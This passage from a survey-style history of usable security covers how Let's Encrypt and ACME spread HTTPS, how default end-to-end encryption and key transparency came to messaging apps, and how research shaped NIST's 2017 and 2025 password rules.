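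Four participants never got HTTPS working. Most of the others earned a B on a standard online test of server security, usually because they had left out the intermediate certificates. Fourteen put the wrong name in their signing request. Six signed their own certificate and tried to upload it to the certificate authority. Participants visited an average of 60 web pages each looking for instructions, which often contradicted one another.

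Ordinary operators probably did worse, since they had less training and a harder task. Krombholz and colleagues interviewed seven security auditors, who said they often found similarly weak configurations in companies and wanted web servers to come with HTTPS already on.

This study's sessions began eleven days after Let's Encrypt opened, so it could not have shaped the service. But Let's Encrypt did grow partly out of a different kind of university research. In 2012 Alex Halderman's group at the University of Michigan, which also worked on the 2013 scan, began working with Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, to design a protocol for issuing certificates automatically. A team at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, was separately planning a free certificate authority, and the two teams merged in 2013. They believed that the difficulty of using certificates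 was a more serious problem than any weakness in their security.

### How a server gets its own certificate

The protocol is called ACME (Automated Certificate Management Environment). Bob installs an ACME client, a program on his server that communicates with Let's Encrypt for him.

1. Account. The client generates a key pair and registers the public key with Let's Encrypt. It signs its later requests with the private key, so Bob needs no password.
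2. Order. The client asks for a certificate for bob.example.
3. Challenge. Let's Encrypt sends back a random string of characters and a list of ways to prove control of the domain. The most common is to publish the string in a file at a particular address on the site.
4. Proof. The client creates the file and tells Let's Encrypt, which fetches it over the web. Someone who did not control bob.example could not normally have put it there.
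5. Issuance. The client sends a signing request with the public key that the website will use. Let's Encrypt signs the certificate and returns it.
6. Renewal. ACME has no separate procedure for this. Before the certificate expires, the client simply orders another one.

Bob's client may also install the certificate. Certbot, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's client, edits the settings of common web servers, tests the result, and undoes its changes if the test fails.

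Let's Encrypt's staff cannot issue certificates by hand or make exceptions, which prevents some human errors and keeps costs low. The organisation spent about $3 million in 2018. Aas and colleagues argue that low prices and automation depend on each other. A certificate authority could not afford to give away millions of certificates if people had to process them, and automatic renewal is less useful if it stops when a customer's credit card expires.

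Let's Encrypt also made its certificates last only 90 days. This limits how long a thief can use a stolen private key, which matters because some browsers never check whether an authority has cancelled a certificate. It also pushes operators to automate, since few people want to renew certificates by hand every three months. In January 2019, only 2.2% of popular sites using Let's Encrypt had an expired certificate, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites, even though shorter lifetimes require more frequent renewal.

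### Testing Certbot against the old process

Tiefenau, von Zezschwitz and colleagues (2019), in *A Usability Evaluation of Let's Encrypt and Certbot*, had 31 computer science students set up HTTPS twice, once with Certbot and once through a traditional certificate authority's website. About half started with each method. They did not exclude less skilled students and counted anyone who needed substantial help as having failed.

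With Certbot, 28 of the 31 people succeeded, compared with 16 using the traditional process. The 16 who succeeded with both took a median of 65 minutes with the traditional process and 18 with Certbot.

The cryptography caused little of the trouble. Everyone who reached the certificate signing request created one, using commands from a website. People failed later, when they had to edit the web server's settings, find the right folder or restart the server. Certbot helped most by automating these tasks. A redesign focused on explaining keys and certificates would not have addressed them.

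Automation did little to improve the security of the finished servers. Nearly everyone who completed both tasks earned a grade in the A range with either method. However, three Certbot users got certificates that did not cover the "www" version of their site's address, which Certbot had not prompted them to include, so some of their visitors would have seen a warning. Participants found Certbot less transparent, and one called it a black box.

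The result is more convincing than those of two earlier experiments by Bernhard and colleagues, which Tiefenau and colleagues review. In one, four of nine people succeeded with Let's Encrypt and none with a traditional authority. In the other, three of five succeeded with each. Let's Encrypt was already the world's largest certificate authority by 2019, so the user tests confirmed its success rather than causing it.

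### How fast HTTPS spread

Let's Encrypt had issued 100 million certificates by June 2017 and a billion about two and a half years later, according to Changelog's *Securing the web with Let's Encrypt*. The number of certificates is a poor measure of how much browsing they protect, because one site can use many certificates and few people may visit it. Felt, Barnes and colleagues therefore combined browser telemetry with scans of websites in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*. The table adds Google's Chrome figures, as reported by Aas and colleagues, and Firefox figures from BetaNews' *HTTPS now protects half of all web traffic* (2017). A site uses HTTPS "by default" if it redirects visitors from an unencrypted connection to HTTPS.

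| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome page loads over HTTPS, range across platforms | 30–45% (2015) | 72–95% (2019) | Aas and colleagues |
| Firefox traffic over HTTPS | 38% (October 2015) | 53% (February 2017) | BetaNews |
| 100 popular non-Google sites, HTTPS by default | 24% (February 2016) | 44% (February 2017) | Felt and colleagues |
| Top million sites, HTTPS available | 30% (April 2016) | 40% (February 2017) | Felt and colleagues |
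| Top million sites, HTTPS by default | 5% (April 2016) | 10% (February 2017) | Felt and colleagues |

Every measure of HTTPS use rose, but the measures can't be compared directly. In an example from Felt and colleagues, Alice and Bob each search on Google, which uses HTTPS, and read the same nine unencrypted results. Alice opens each result in a new tab, so one of her ten page loads is encrypted. Bob returns to the search page after each result, so about half of his are. HTTPS use also varied widely between countries. In February 2017, 63% of page loads in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS in the United States, compared with 36% in Japan.

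Most page visits used HTTPS well before most websites supported it. Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) pointed out that this was only because the minority of sites that did support it were popular.

### What caused the growth

Low prices alone do not seem to have been enough to spread HTTPS. The certificate authority StartCom had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011, but it did not grow as much as Let's Encrypt. StartCom's customers had to do more work by hand, and it charged them to cancel a certificate. By combining free certificates with full automation, Let's Encrypt made it practical for companies that host websites to switch on HTTPS for all their customers.

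The website builder Wix automatically provided Let's Encrypt certificates for nearly 4 million site names. At the cheapest 2015 list price, these certificates would have cost about $270 million a year. The largest providers that automatically gave every customer a certificate accounted for 34% of the site names using Let's Encrypt. About half of all domains with Let's Encrypt certificates got them through cPanel, a control panel that many hosting companies provide. HTTPS had become a secure default for many small sites, whose owners may never have known they needed a certificate.

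Let's Encrypt's certificates also worked in existing browsers, because IdenTrust, an authority those browsers trusted, vouched for them. A rival system called DANE required browsers and websites to change together. No major browser supported it, so websites had no reason to adopt it.

Let's Encrypt can't explain most of the growth in encrypted browsing. In September 2019 its certificates protected only 3.7% of new secure connections in a test version of Firefox, although the share of Chrome page loads using HTTPS had roughly doubled since 2015. Much of that increase must have come from large sites, which could easily afford a few hundred dollars a year for certificates. Felt and colleagues attribute the change among top sites to public demand and to new browser features that worked only over HTTPS. They credit Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms such as Squarespace with the growth among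 smaller sites.

Aas and colleagues also tracked about 141,000 consistently popular sites. The number without HTTPS fell by 41,780 between 2015 and January 2019, when 30,229 of the sites were using Let's Encrypt. Even if all 30,229 were new to HTTPS, more than a quarter of the sites that had adopted it since 2015 must have been using other certificate issuers.

Google also began favouring HTTPS sites in its search rankings, but it described this as "a very lightweight signal", and Felt and colleagues did not measure its effect. In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox started warning people who were about to enter passwords or card numbers on unencrypted pages. Chrome later labelled every unencrypted page "Not Secure". These warnings probably encouraged later adoption, but they came too late to explain most of the growth up to February 2017, except where site owners switched in anticipation of them.

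These pressures overlapped, and websites were not randomly assigned to them, so how much each contributed to the spread of HTTPS is unknown. The evidence best supports the view that free automatic certificates mattered most for small sites, while browser policy and public pressure mattered most for large ones.

### Browsers stop treating HTTPS as special

As HTTPS became normal, people could learn less about a site from its lock icon. Chrome replaced its lock with a neutral settings icon in September 2023, because people often took the lock to mean that a site was trustworthy. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites already used HTTPS in 2018. Krombholz, Busse and colleagues (2020) found in interviews for *If HTTPS Were Secure, I Wouldn't Need 2FA* that most participants confused encrypting a connection with verifying who is at the other end.

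Browsers could instead warn about sites without HTTPS. In October 2026, Google made Chrome warn all users by default before opening an unencrypted public website, a setting that had been optional since 2022. In *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain why the "Not Secure" label was inadequate. People may not notice it, it can't appear on a page that immediately redirects, and it appears only after the browser has exposed their data.

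In 2015, a warning before insecure pages load would have interrupted more than half of page loads, and people would soon have learned to dismiss it. *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Google now expects most users never to see the warning, and that Chrome does not repeat it for sites a user has approved. The earlier experiments on certificate warnings tried to make people respond better to frequent false alarms. The spread of HTTPS instead made this new warning rare enough to be worth showing.

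Browser makers are also forcing the remaining operators to automate. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate authorities agree rules, voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of a certificate in stages. The limit fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. An organisation with 500 certificates will then have to make nearly 4,000 replacements a year, which is hardly feasible by hand.

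Automation also makes it easier to change the cryptography behind certificates. On 3 December 2026, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that Chrome intends to stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys, a common type, from 15 March 2027. Visitors to a site whose certificate depends on such a key will then see a full-page warning. Any 90-day certificate in use on the day of the announcement will expire before the deadline, so an automated site will get a suitable replacement through ordinary renewal if its issuer has changed keys in time. Operators with longer-lasting certificates may have to notice the announcement and act on it.

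### Phishing sites and dependence on one issuer

The most common complaint about Let's Encrypt is that it gives certificates to phishing sites, and some critics want certificate authorities to refuse such sites. Aas and colleagues reply that an authority can't see what a site contains, and that the content can change long after the certificate is issued. An authority can also block only whole domains, so one malicious advertisement could take down a news site. Let's Encrypt used to check Google's list of dangerous sites before issuing a certificate, but stopped for these reasons. Browsers can check individual pages and warn visitors directly.

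This reply is mostly convincing, because a certificate confirms only who controls an address, not whether they are honest. However, free certificates made it cheaper for phishing sites to display a lock while people still trusted it. More expensive certificates, for which authorities checked a company's legal identity, offered little protection, since studies found that visitors did not notice or understand the difference.

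Another concern is that too much of the web depends on one organisation. In January 2019, 57% of all valid certificates came from Let's Encrypt. If it stopped working for long enough, browsers would start showing warnings for millions of sites, and shorter certificate lifetimes leave less time to fix a problem. A flaw in its checks could also affect many sites at once. In early 2018 the security researcher Franz Rosén showed that one of these checks could let an attacker obtain certificates for other people's sites on some shared servers. Let's Encrypt immediately disabled that check and later replaced it.

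ACME reduces this dependence because it is an open standard that any authority can adopt, so Bob's client can order from another issuer if he has configured one. Concentration adds less to the risk of impersonation than it may seem, because browsers accept a certificate for bob.example from any authority they trust, which exposes Bob to the weakest of them even if he has never used it. An outage is the greater danger, and a second issuer protects Bob only if his client can switch to it before his certificate expires.

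## Encrypted messaging by default, 2014 to 2026

Hosting companies could switch on HTTPS for their customers because they ran the servers. A messaging company has even more control because it writes the app at both ends of every conversation. Apple was the first to use this control on a large scale. According to Apple's *Advancing iMessage security*, iMessage has encrypted messages end to end by default since it launched in 2011. WhatsApp finished introducing the same default for over a billion people in April 2016.

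### Alice's first message to Bob

WhatsApp and Signal, a smaller app built around privacy, both use the Signal Protocol for encryption. Schröder, Huber and colleagues (2016) describe how the protocol sets up a conversation in *When SIGNAL hits the Fan*.

1. Registration. Bob installs the app, and the server confirms his phone number with a text message or call. The app generates a long-term "identity" key pair, a second key pair whose public key it signs with the first, and 100 key pairs for single use. It uploads the public keys to the server.
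2. Lookup. When Alice first writes to Bob, her app requests his keys. The server sends his identity key, his signed key and one of the single-use keys.
3. Agreement. Alice's app combines these with her own keys to compute a shared secret, and stores Bob's identity key for later.
4. Sending. The app derives a fresh key from the secret for each message and encrypts the message with it.
5. Receipt. Bob's app computes the same secret from its own private keys and Alice's public ones, and decrypts the message.

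Alice can message Bob even when his phone is off, because the server already holds keys for him. She sees none of these steps. Of the tasks PGP required, only installing the program is left. She can't encrypt with her own key by mistake, because she never has to choose a key.

WhatsApp introduced default encryption in stages, starting in 2014 with some messages on Android phones, according to Quartz's *WhatsApp, the world's most popular messaging service, just turned on encryption*. On 5 April 2016, the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike announced that the Signal Protocol now covered every message and call between people using the latest version of the app, on seven kinds of phone (moxie0, 2016, *WhatsApp's Signal Protocol integration is now complete*).

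People with older versions still sent and received unencrypted messages. Once Alice's app had detected that Bob's supported encryption, it sent him only encrypted messages, even if he seemed to have gone back to an old version. Otherwise an attacker could have faked an old version to make her app send readable text. The unencrypted mode disappeared when the old versions expired.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF, wrote that hundreds of millions of people were using end-to-end encryption for the first time that week.

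### Checking keys by hand

This convenience depends on the server handing out the right keys. Suppose an attacker called Mallory controls the server. It sends Alice a public key that belongs to Mallory instead of Bob. Mallory decrypts Alice's message, reads it, encrypts it again with Bob's real key and passes it on. Neither Alice nor Bob sees anything unusual.

The apps let people check for interception. WhatsApp computes a 60-digit code from Alice's and Bob's public keys, and the two can read it to each other or scan it from each other's screens. If the codes differ, someone may be intercepting their messages. WhatsApp can also tell Alice when Bob's code changes, but in 2016 she had to opt in to these notices. The code usually changes because Bob has a new phone.

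Schröder and colleagues tested this kind of check on 28 computer science students, who used Signal to chat with "Bob", an experimenter in another room. Partway through, the researchers began intercepting the conversation. Messages stopped going through, and Signal showed a notice that Bob's key had changed. In their instructions, the researchers asked participants to verify Bob's identity and told them they could call him into the room.

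Twenty-one of the 28 participants failed to compare keys, and 13 of them believed they had verified Bob. Six thought they had done so by accepting the new key, which was the attacker's. Others met Bob or asked him questions, which confirmed that he was real and had received their messages, but didn't rule out that someone else had read them. Seven participants compared the keys correctly and saw that they did not match. Only three of these suspected an attack, and another three thought the app was broken.

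In *Is that you, Alice?* (2017), Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues had pairs of friends try WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger. One friend had to get a credit card number from the other, after making sure that it was really the friend and that nobody else could read the messages. Among the first 12 pairs, the success rate across the three apps was 14%. Most people relied on a familiar face or voice, or asked questions that only their friend could answer. An attacker intercepting the conversation would pass these tests by relaying the real friend's answers.

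Another 24 pairs first read six slides explaining that each person has a "key" and that both friends should see the same one. Their success rate was 79%, ranging from 63% with Messenger to 96% with Viber. Viber showed the key only during a call that people started from the checking screen. On average, finding the check took 3.2 minutes and completing it took 7.8. The paper also reported that people found Messenger's check faster than WhatsApp's, but USENIX's *Errata Slip* (2017) withdrew that finding because of a calculation error.

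The 79% figure probably overestimates how many people would catch an attack. Ten of the 24 pairs sent the key as a text through Messenger, and seven did so through WhatsApp, although an attacker could change the digits on the way. The researchers called these methods less secure but did not count them as failures. Outside the laboratory, few people have a reason to look for the check.

The same group later modified Signal to make the check easier (Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues, *Action Needed!*). But even a good manual check does not work for group chats. Each pair of members has its own code, so a chat with n people needs n(n − 1)/2 checks. Meta (2023), which owns WhatsApp, points out that 100 people would need 4,950 checks. At 7.8 minutes each, these would take about 640 hours. Whenever someone gets a new phone, members have to repeat 99 checks.

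### Key transparency

Software can do most of this checking. *CONIKS* (Melara, Blankstein and colleagues, 2015) proposed a method now called key transparency. Bob's phone has his real key, so it can recognise a false one. If Bob can also be sure that Alice sees the same directory of keys, they no longer need to compare codes.

- The server arranges all accounts and their public keys in a tree. Every entry has a digest, and every point above it has a digest computed from the two below, h = H(left, right), where H is the function that produces digests. The digest at the top, called the root, changes if any key in the directory changes.
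- At regular intervals, the server signs and publishes the root, together with a digest of the previous signed root. It therefore can't quietly rewrite the directory's history.
- When Alice's app looks up Bob's key, the server also sends the digests along the path from his entry to the root. The app recomputes the root from them. With a billion accounts, the path has only about 30 steps, because 2³⁰ is roughly a billion.
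- Bob's app regularly looks up his own entry and alerts him if it finds a key that isn't his.
- Auditors check that the server publishes the same root to everyone.

To deceive Alice, the server must either put Mallory's key in the shared directory, where Bob's app will find it, or show Alice a different directory with a different root. In the second case, it has to keep the two versions separate forever, or someone will notice. Melara and colleagues calculated that each user's app would download less than 20 kilobytes a day for its checks, even with billions of users.

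The method detects attacks but does not prevent them. Mallory can read messages until Bob's app next checks the directory, and Melara and colleagues assume that the company cares about its reputation and wants to avoid being caught.

Meta announced key transparency for WhatsApp in April 2023 and credited CONIKS and two later academic systems, SEEMless and Parakeet. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, now audits WhatsApp's key directory. Its engineers Meunier and Galicer write in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages* that they want such checks built in by default, so that nobody has to scan a code again.

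Apple added a version of key transparency to test releases of its software in October 2023, according to MacRumors' *iMessage Contact Key Verification Added in iOS 17.2 and macOS Sonoma 14.2* (2023). Users have to turn it on, and 9to5Mac noted that nobody had yet seen the attack it guards against in the wild. *Auditing Key Transparency* (Galicer, Lewi and Meunier, 2025) mentions a similar announcement by the email service ProtonMail. Meta extended the method to one-to-one chats on Messenger, where the directory gains hundreds of thousands of keys about every two minutes (*Key transparency comes to Messenger*, 2025).

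Signal followed in August 2026. Its app requires recent signatures from three auditors, run by Signal itself, Cloudflare and the security firm Trail of Bits (2026). The firm says a malicious server could show people different directories for at most a week before their apps began showing warnings.

Signal's automatic key verification still requires some work from users. Signal checks Alice's own entry without her involvement, but to check Bob's, she needs his phone number and must open a screen and tap a button (Yen, 2026, *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*). If Bob's app finds a false key, Bob has to warn Alice some other way.

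The warning may also be a problem. Trail of Bits reports that when the app finds an unexpected key, it tells the user that automatic verification is "currently unavailable", a message that can also appear for harmless reasons. If people see it often, they may become habituated to it, as they can to browser warnings. Neither Meta nor Signal mentions in its announcement any testing of how people respond to a failed check.

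### Why people use encrypted messengers

Most people who use these apps did not choose them for their encryption. Abu-Salma, Danilova and colleagues (2017), in *Obstacles to the Adoption of Secure Communication Tools*, interviewed 60 people in Britain, most of them students. Fifty said they most often used the tools that most of their contacts used. Twenty considered Telegram more secure than WhatsApp but used WhatsApp because Telegram did not then support calls.

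Telegram encrypted messages end to end only in a separate "Secret Chat" mode. None of the participants who had Telegram used this mode for their one-to-one conversations, because they found switching to it a nuisance or forgot to. One woman had joined because her father recommended Telegram as safe from eavesdropping by the company, but she used the ordinary mode, which lacked that protection.

Abu-Salma and colleagues conclude that usability is not the main obstacle to adoption. Their participants complained about awkward tools but mostly stopped using them for other reasons. However, none of the 60 participants used a PGP-based tool, so the interviews mainly compare apps that were already fairly easy to use. Usability could still be necessary for widespread use, even if it doesn't decide which of the easy apps people pick.

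WhatsApp did not have to persuade people to switch apps, because it encrypted one their contacts already used. Usability research seems to have had little direct influence on this decision. The founders' announcement, *end-to-end encryption*, cites the threat from hackers and oppressive governments, and Jan Koum's childhood in the Soviet Union, where people could not speak freely. Both studies of key checking came after WhatsApp added encryption. The designers of the Signal Protocol may have learned from the PGP studies that ordinary people cannot manage keys, but Marlinspike's announcement does not mention those studies, and Apple had already hidden the keys from users in 2011.

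In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the extent of government surveillance. Few ordinary people had wanted strong protection for their messages before then, according to *Why WhatsApp's Encryption Embrace Is a Landmark Event* (Meyer, 2016). Most messaging apps did not protect messages, according to *How Secure is TextSecure?* (Frosch, Mainka and colleagues, 2016). The timing suggests that the disclosures contributed to the spread of default encryption, though Apple had encrypted iMessage by default without them. They may have influenced engineers and executives more than users. In the interviews, 58 of 60 people believed that intelligence agencies, service providers or skilled attackers could break into any tool, which gave them little reason to demand a more secure one.

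The evidence that research mattered is stronger for key transparency, since Meta built WhatsApp's system on published academic designs. Cryptographers produced those designs, but usability findings helped motivate them. Melara and colleagues justified CONIKS partly by citing two decades of experience with PGP, which suggested that checking keys by hand was error-prone and irritating.

### Instagram removes its opt-in

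Meta has tried both defaults and opt-ins. WhatsApp has encrypted everything by default since 2016. Messenger added opt-in encryption that year and began making it the default in December 2023. On Instagram, people in "some areas" could turn encryption on one chat at a time, until Meta removed the option on 8 May 2026. In Engadget's *Meta is killing end-to-end encryption in Instagram DMs*, a spokesperson said that "very few people were opting in", without giving a number, and that anyone who wanted encryption could use WhatsApp.

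Critics replied that the design had guaranteed low use. EFF described turning encryption on as a four-step process that few people knew about. The steering committee of the Global Encryption Coalition (2026) argued that Meta should have made encryption the default instead, though it accepted that features such as media sharing would need rebuilding. The interviews about Telegram support the critics, since even people who valued security did not use its opt-in mode. Low use of Instagram's encryption is therefore weak evidence of how many people would have wanted it by default.

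Meta may have had other reasons. *Built to fail* (Sifaoui, 2026) cites internal documents projecting that default encryption could cut Meta's reports of abuse to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children by around 65%. Eleven days after the change, a US law took effect requiring platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, although Sifaoui found no proof that the timing was deliberate. In *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted* (Gioino, 2026), Brian Long, who runs a security training company, says encryption stops safety teams from warning people about scams. TikTok gives safety as its reason for not offering end-to-end encryption.

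These arguments apply equally to WhatsApp and Messenger, where Meta has kept encryption. Sifaoui attributes this difference to how easy it is to remove an option few people use, whereas removing WhatsApp's default would be technically and politically difficult. Instagram users who still want encryption can move a conversation to WhatsApp, as Meta suggested, but only if the other person uses it too.

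## How research changed password rules, 1999 to 2025

Messaging apps managed encryption keys for their users, but people still had to invent and remember their own passwords. For decades, employers and websites told them to mix letters, digits and symbols, and to change passwords every few months. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for US government systems, advised against both rules in 2017 and prohibited them in 2025.

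Requiring regular password changes goes back at least to a 1985 US Defense Department guideline. Cracking a password could take months at the time, so changing it sooner might defeat the attack. A change would also lock out anyone who had secretly learned the old password.

### Rules that people could not follow

Adams and Sasse studied how such rules affected the people who had to follow them. They collected 139 responses to a web questionnaire, about half from a technology company and the rest from organisations around the world. They then interviewed 30 people from the technology company and a construction firm, and let them bring up problems the researchers had not thought of.

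Half of the respondents said they wrote their passwords down. The other half left the question blank, so the true share may have been higher. Half also used passwords with a common element, and many used a series such as name1, name2 and name3 when they had to change passwords. Adams and Sasse thought people wrote these passwords down because similar items are easy to mix up and therefore harder to remember. One employee said he had to write his down because it changed every month. Another said constant changes led to passwords that a cracking program could guess within seconds.

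Some rules also conflicted with how people worked. The technology company gave everyone an individual password, partly so that it could trace who had done what, but people who worked in teams wanted to share. The only interviewee who had realised that the company could track him used his colleagues' passwords for certain transactions, so that they would be blamed if anything went wrong.

Users did make mistakes. One thought a stranger would be unlikely to guess his wife's maiden name. But security departments had rarely told people how to choose good passwords or how attackers guess them. At the construction firm, where the threats were obvious, people took very good care of their own passwords. Adams and Sasse concluded that most users cared about security when they saw a need for it, and that forced password changes made organisations less secure overall.

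The interviews are good evidence of how password expiry can backfire, but not of how often it did, because the study relied on what people reported and had no comparison group whose passwords never expired.

### What a minute a day costs

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that people who ignore security advice are often being rational, because everyone has to spend time following it constantly but attacks harm only a few.

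His test was that advice is worth following only if its cost is less than Δp × H, where Δp is how much the advice reduces a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm a victim suffers. He applied this test to the advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing.

1. Phishing caught about 0.37% of users a year. If each victim spent 10 hours sorting out the damage, the average loss was 0.0037 × 600 minutes, or 2.22 minutes per user per year.
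2. If checking addresses takes a minute a day, it costs each user 365 minutes a year. This is 164 times the expected loss, even if the checking prevents every attack.
3. About 180 million American adults were online. If their time is worth $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage, then a minute a day from all of them costs $15.9 billion a year. Phishers stole about $60 million a year, and by the same valuation the victims' lost time was worth another $96 million.

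The minute a day is an assumption, but the conclusion hardly depends on it, because even advice that prevented all phishing would have to take less than 0.4 seconds a day to break even.

Herley could not do the same calculation for passwords, because nobody knew how many break-ins were due to weak, reused or old ones. He did estimate the burden of a rule against reuse. A typical user had 25 accounts but only 6.5 passwords, so the rule would make her remember almost four times as many. He also noted that making passwords expire helps only if a thief waits weeks before using a stolen one.

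The main objection is that a choice can be rational for an individual but bad for everyone else. US banks reimbursed most victims of online fraud, and federal rules limited a customer's liability to $50 if she reported the loss within two days, even if she had been careless. She therefore had little reason to take precautions, even when the savings to her bank would have outweighed her effort. The gap between individual and shared risk can be wider at work, where an employee with a weak password risks little herself but may expose every customer's records.

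Herley's comparison partly addresses this objection because it includes everyone's time and all the money stolen, whoever bears the loss. It leaves out some of the harm, such as banks' support costs and damaged reputations. Many people were also already careful when the losses occurred, and phishing would probably increase if everyone stopped checking. But the harm would have to be about 100 times greater to justify spending a minute a day.

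It is harder to judge whether password expiry is worthwhile at work. If 1,000 employees each spend five minutes on a new password four times a year, their employer loses 333 hours of work. One serious break-in could easily cost more than that, so the answer depends on how many break-ins expiry prevents.

### Guessing the new password from the old one

Password expiry can shut out an attacker who has learned a password, but only if he can't guess the next one. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) tested this on real accounts at the University of North Carolina. The university made people change their passwords every three months and did not let them reuse one within a year. Each password needed at least eight characters, including a letter, a digit and a symbol.

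The researchers obtained the stored passwords of 10,374 closed accounts, four to 15 per account, in the order their owners had chosen them. The university had put each password through a one-way function, so the researchers first had to crack as many as they could. They ended up with 7,752 accounts for which they knew an old password and could check guesses at a later one.

They then listed 534 small changes that people might make, such as replacing "1" with "2" (turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2"), capitalising a letter or moving the symbols to the front. Their program used four-fifths of the accounts to learn which changes worked most often, then tried them in that order on the remaining fifth, making up to three changes to each password.

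Given one old password, the program found a later one in 41% of accounts, in under three seconds on average. An attacker could do this by testing guesses on their own computer, for instance against an encrypted file. A login page that locks the account after a few wrong guesses is harder to attack, but the program still broke into 17% of accounts using only the 50 most successful changes to the old password, one at a time. It needed about four guesses on average for each of those accounts.

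Choosing stronger passwords gave only limited protection. The researchers ranked the accounts by a password-strength formula that NIST had published in 2004. The program succeeded on 54% of accounts in the weakest fifth and 40% in the strongest fifth. It succeeded on 63% of accounts whose owners had made one of these small changes before.

The 41% may be somewhat too high for the university as a whole, because the researchers had to leave out accounts they could not crack. If the program had failed on every excluded account, the figure would have been about 31%. But a real attacker could try more kinds of changes than the program did. Expiry still kept the program out of most accounts, so it has some value against an attacker who already has a password and is slow to use it.

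Zhang and colleagues could not test the claim that password expiry leads people to choose weaker passwords, because they had no similar accounts without expiry for comparison. They suggested abolishing expiry, perhaps in return for making people choose one much stronger password. They advised against rejecting new passwords that resemble old ones, because it would be hard to explain to users which passwords to avoid.

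### Why "Password1!" passes the test

Composition rules, which require passwords to include particular kinds of characters, look effective in theory. Eight lowercase letters allow 26⁸ (about 209 billion) possible passwords. Eight characters drawn from all 95 on a standard US keyboard allow 95⁸ (about 6.6 quadrillion), roughly 32,000 times as many.

This arithmetic applies only to passwords chosen at random. Someone who would have picked "password" will probably respond to the rules with "Password1" or "Password1!", and attackers know to try these early.

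In *Guess again (and again and again)*, Kelley, Komanduri and colleagues pointed out that composition rules had grown more complex without enough research on how to measure a password's strength. They measured strength by simulating the programs attackers use. In *Of Passwords and People*, Egelman, Komanduri and colleagues (2011) analysed how predictable passwords were under different rules, and found that several common beliefs about composition and strength were wrong. They also studied how users behaved and felt, and recommended rules that would produce strong passwords without overburdening people.

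Sites can require longer passwords instead of more complex ones. There are about 250,000 times as many possible passwords of 15 lowercase letters as of eight characters of any kind. People can choose long passwords badly too, but Shay, Komanduri and colleagues wrote in *Can Long Passwords Be Secure and Usable?* that research had suggested requiring longer passwords with fewer other rules could be easier on users and sometimes more secure.

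### From "should not" to "shall not"

NIST publishes its password rules in SP 800-63B. The June 2017 edition said that organisations "SHOULD NOT require memorized secrets to be changed arbitrarily", for example at regular intervals. It also used "SHOULD NOT" for composition rules. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* defined the phrase to mean that a practice was discouraged but not prohibited.

The next revision took almost four years, two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments, according to NIST (2025). The resulting edition of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) states that organisations "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically". It now also uses "SHALL NOT" to prohibit composition rules. Organisations must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

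Other protections replace the old rules. A password must have at least 15 characters if it is the only proof of identity, or eight if the user also needs a second proof. The system must reject passwords on a list of common or leaked ones and explain why. It must also limit the number of wrong guesses and let people use password managers.

The 2025 edition cites research for several of these decisions:

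- On composition rules, it cites Weir and colleagues (2010), who attacked large sets of leaked passwords. NIST took from this work that people respond to the rules in very predictable ways.
- On length, it cites both Egelman and colleagues and Kelley and colleagues.
- On lists of forbidden passwords, it cites a 2017 study by Habib and colleagues, in support of helping users choose again after a rejection.
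- On password managers, it cites Lyastani and colleagues (2018), as evidence that they make people more likely to choose strong passwords.

Lorrie Cranor, who founded the SOUPS conference, co-authored three of these five studies. Usability research therefore contributed directly to the standard. So did analysis of leaked passwords, which showed what people chose for real accounts.

The link to research is less direct for password expiry. The 2025 edition's reference list includes no study of expiry, neither Adams and Sasse's nor Zhang's. But in an answer to a common question about the 2017 edition, NIST gave reasons that closely match their findings. It wrote that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to change them soon, and then make predictable changes, such as increasing a number. NIST probably drew on this research, directly or through others who had read it, though it did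 not credit any particular study.

The change was also slow. NIST first advised against password expiry 18 years after Adams and Sasse's paper and seven years after Zhang's, and took another eight years to prohibit it.

### Where the old rules survive

NIST writes its standard for US federal agencies. Other organisations can choose whether to follow it, and some wanted to. A few months after the 2017 edition appeared, a member of Educause Security Discussion, a mailing list for university security staff, wrote that colleagues asked every week when the old rules would end.

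Many organisations still seem to require regular password changes. *結局、パスワードの定期的な変更は必要なのか?* (2024), an article by the security company Trend Micro, says that many employers in Japan probably still lock staff out of their computers if they don't change their passwords every 90 days or so. A government ministry there also tells the public that regular changes are unnecessary. The company based its claim about employers on an impression rather than a survey, so the claim is poor evidence of how common the practice is. Some websites also require a new password every month or two.

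Herley had anticipated part of the problem when he compared withdrawing security advice to declassifying documents, which has only downsides for the person who decides. An administrator who abolishes password expiry may be blamed for the next break-in, while everyone else gets the time saved. Parkin observed that some companies made passwords expire less often instead of abolishing expiry.

An organisation that follows all of NIST's password rules is still exposed to phishing, and the 2025 edition does not classify any password as phishing-resistant. Zhang and colleagues had already concluded in 2010 that organisations should eventually stop relying on passwords alone.

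## Security keys and passkeys, 2014 to 2026

Better password rules can't stop phishing, but by 2014 inventors had been proposing replacements for passwords for decades without success. That year Google began offering its users security keys, small hardware devices that prove a user's identity by signing a challenge. Passkeys brought the same method to phones, computers and password managers from 2022.

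### What a replacement has to beat

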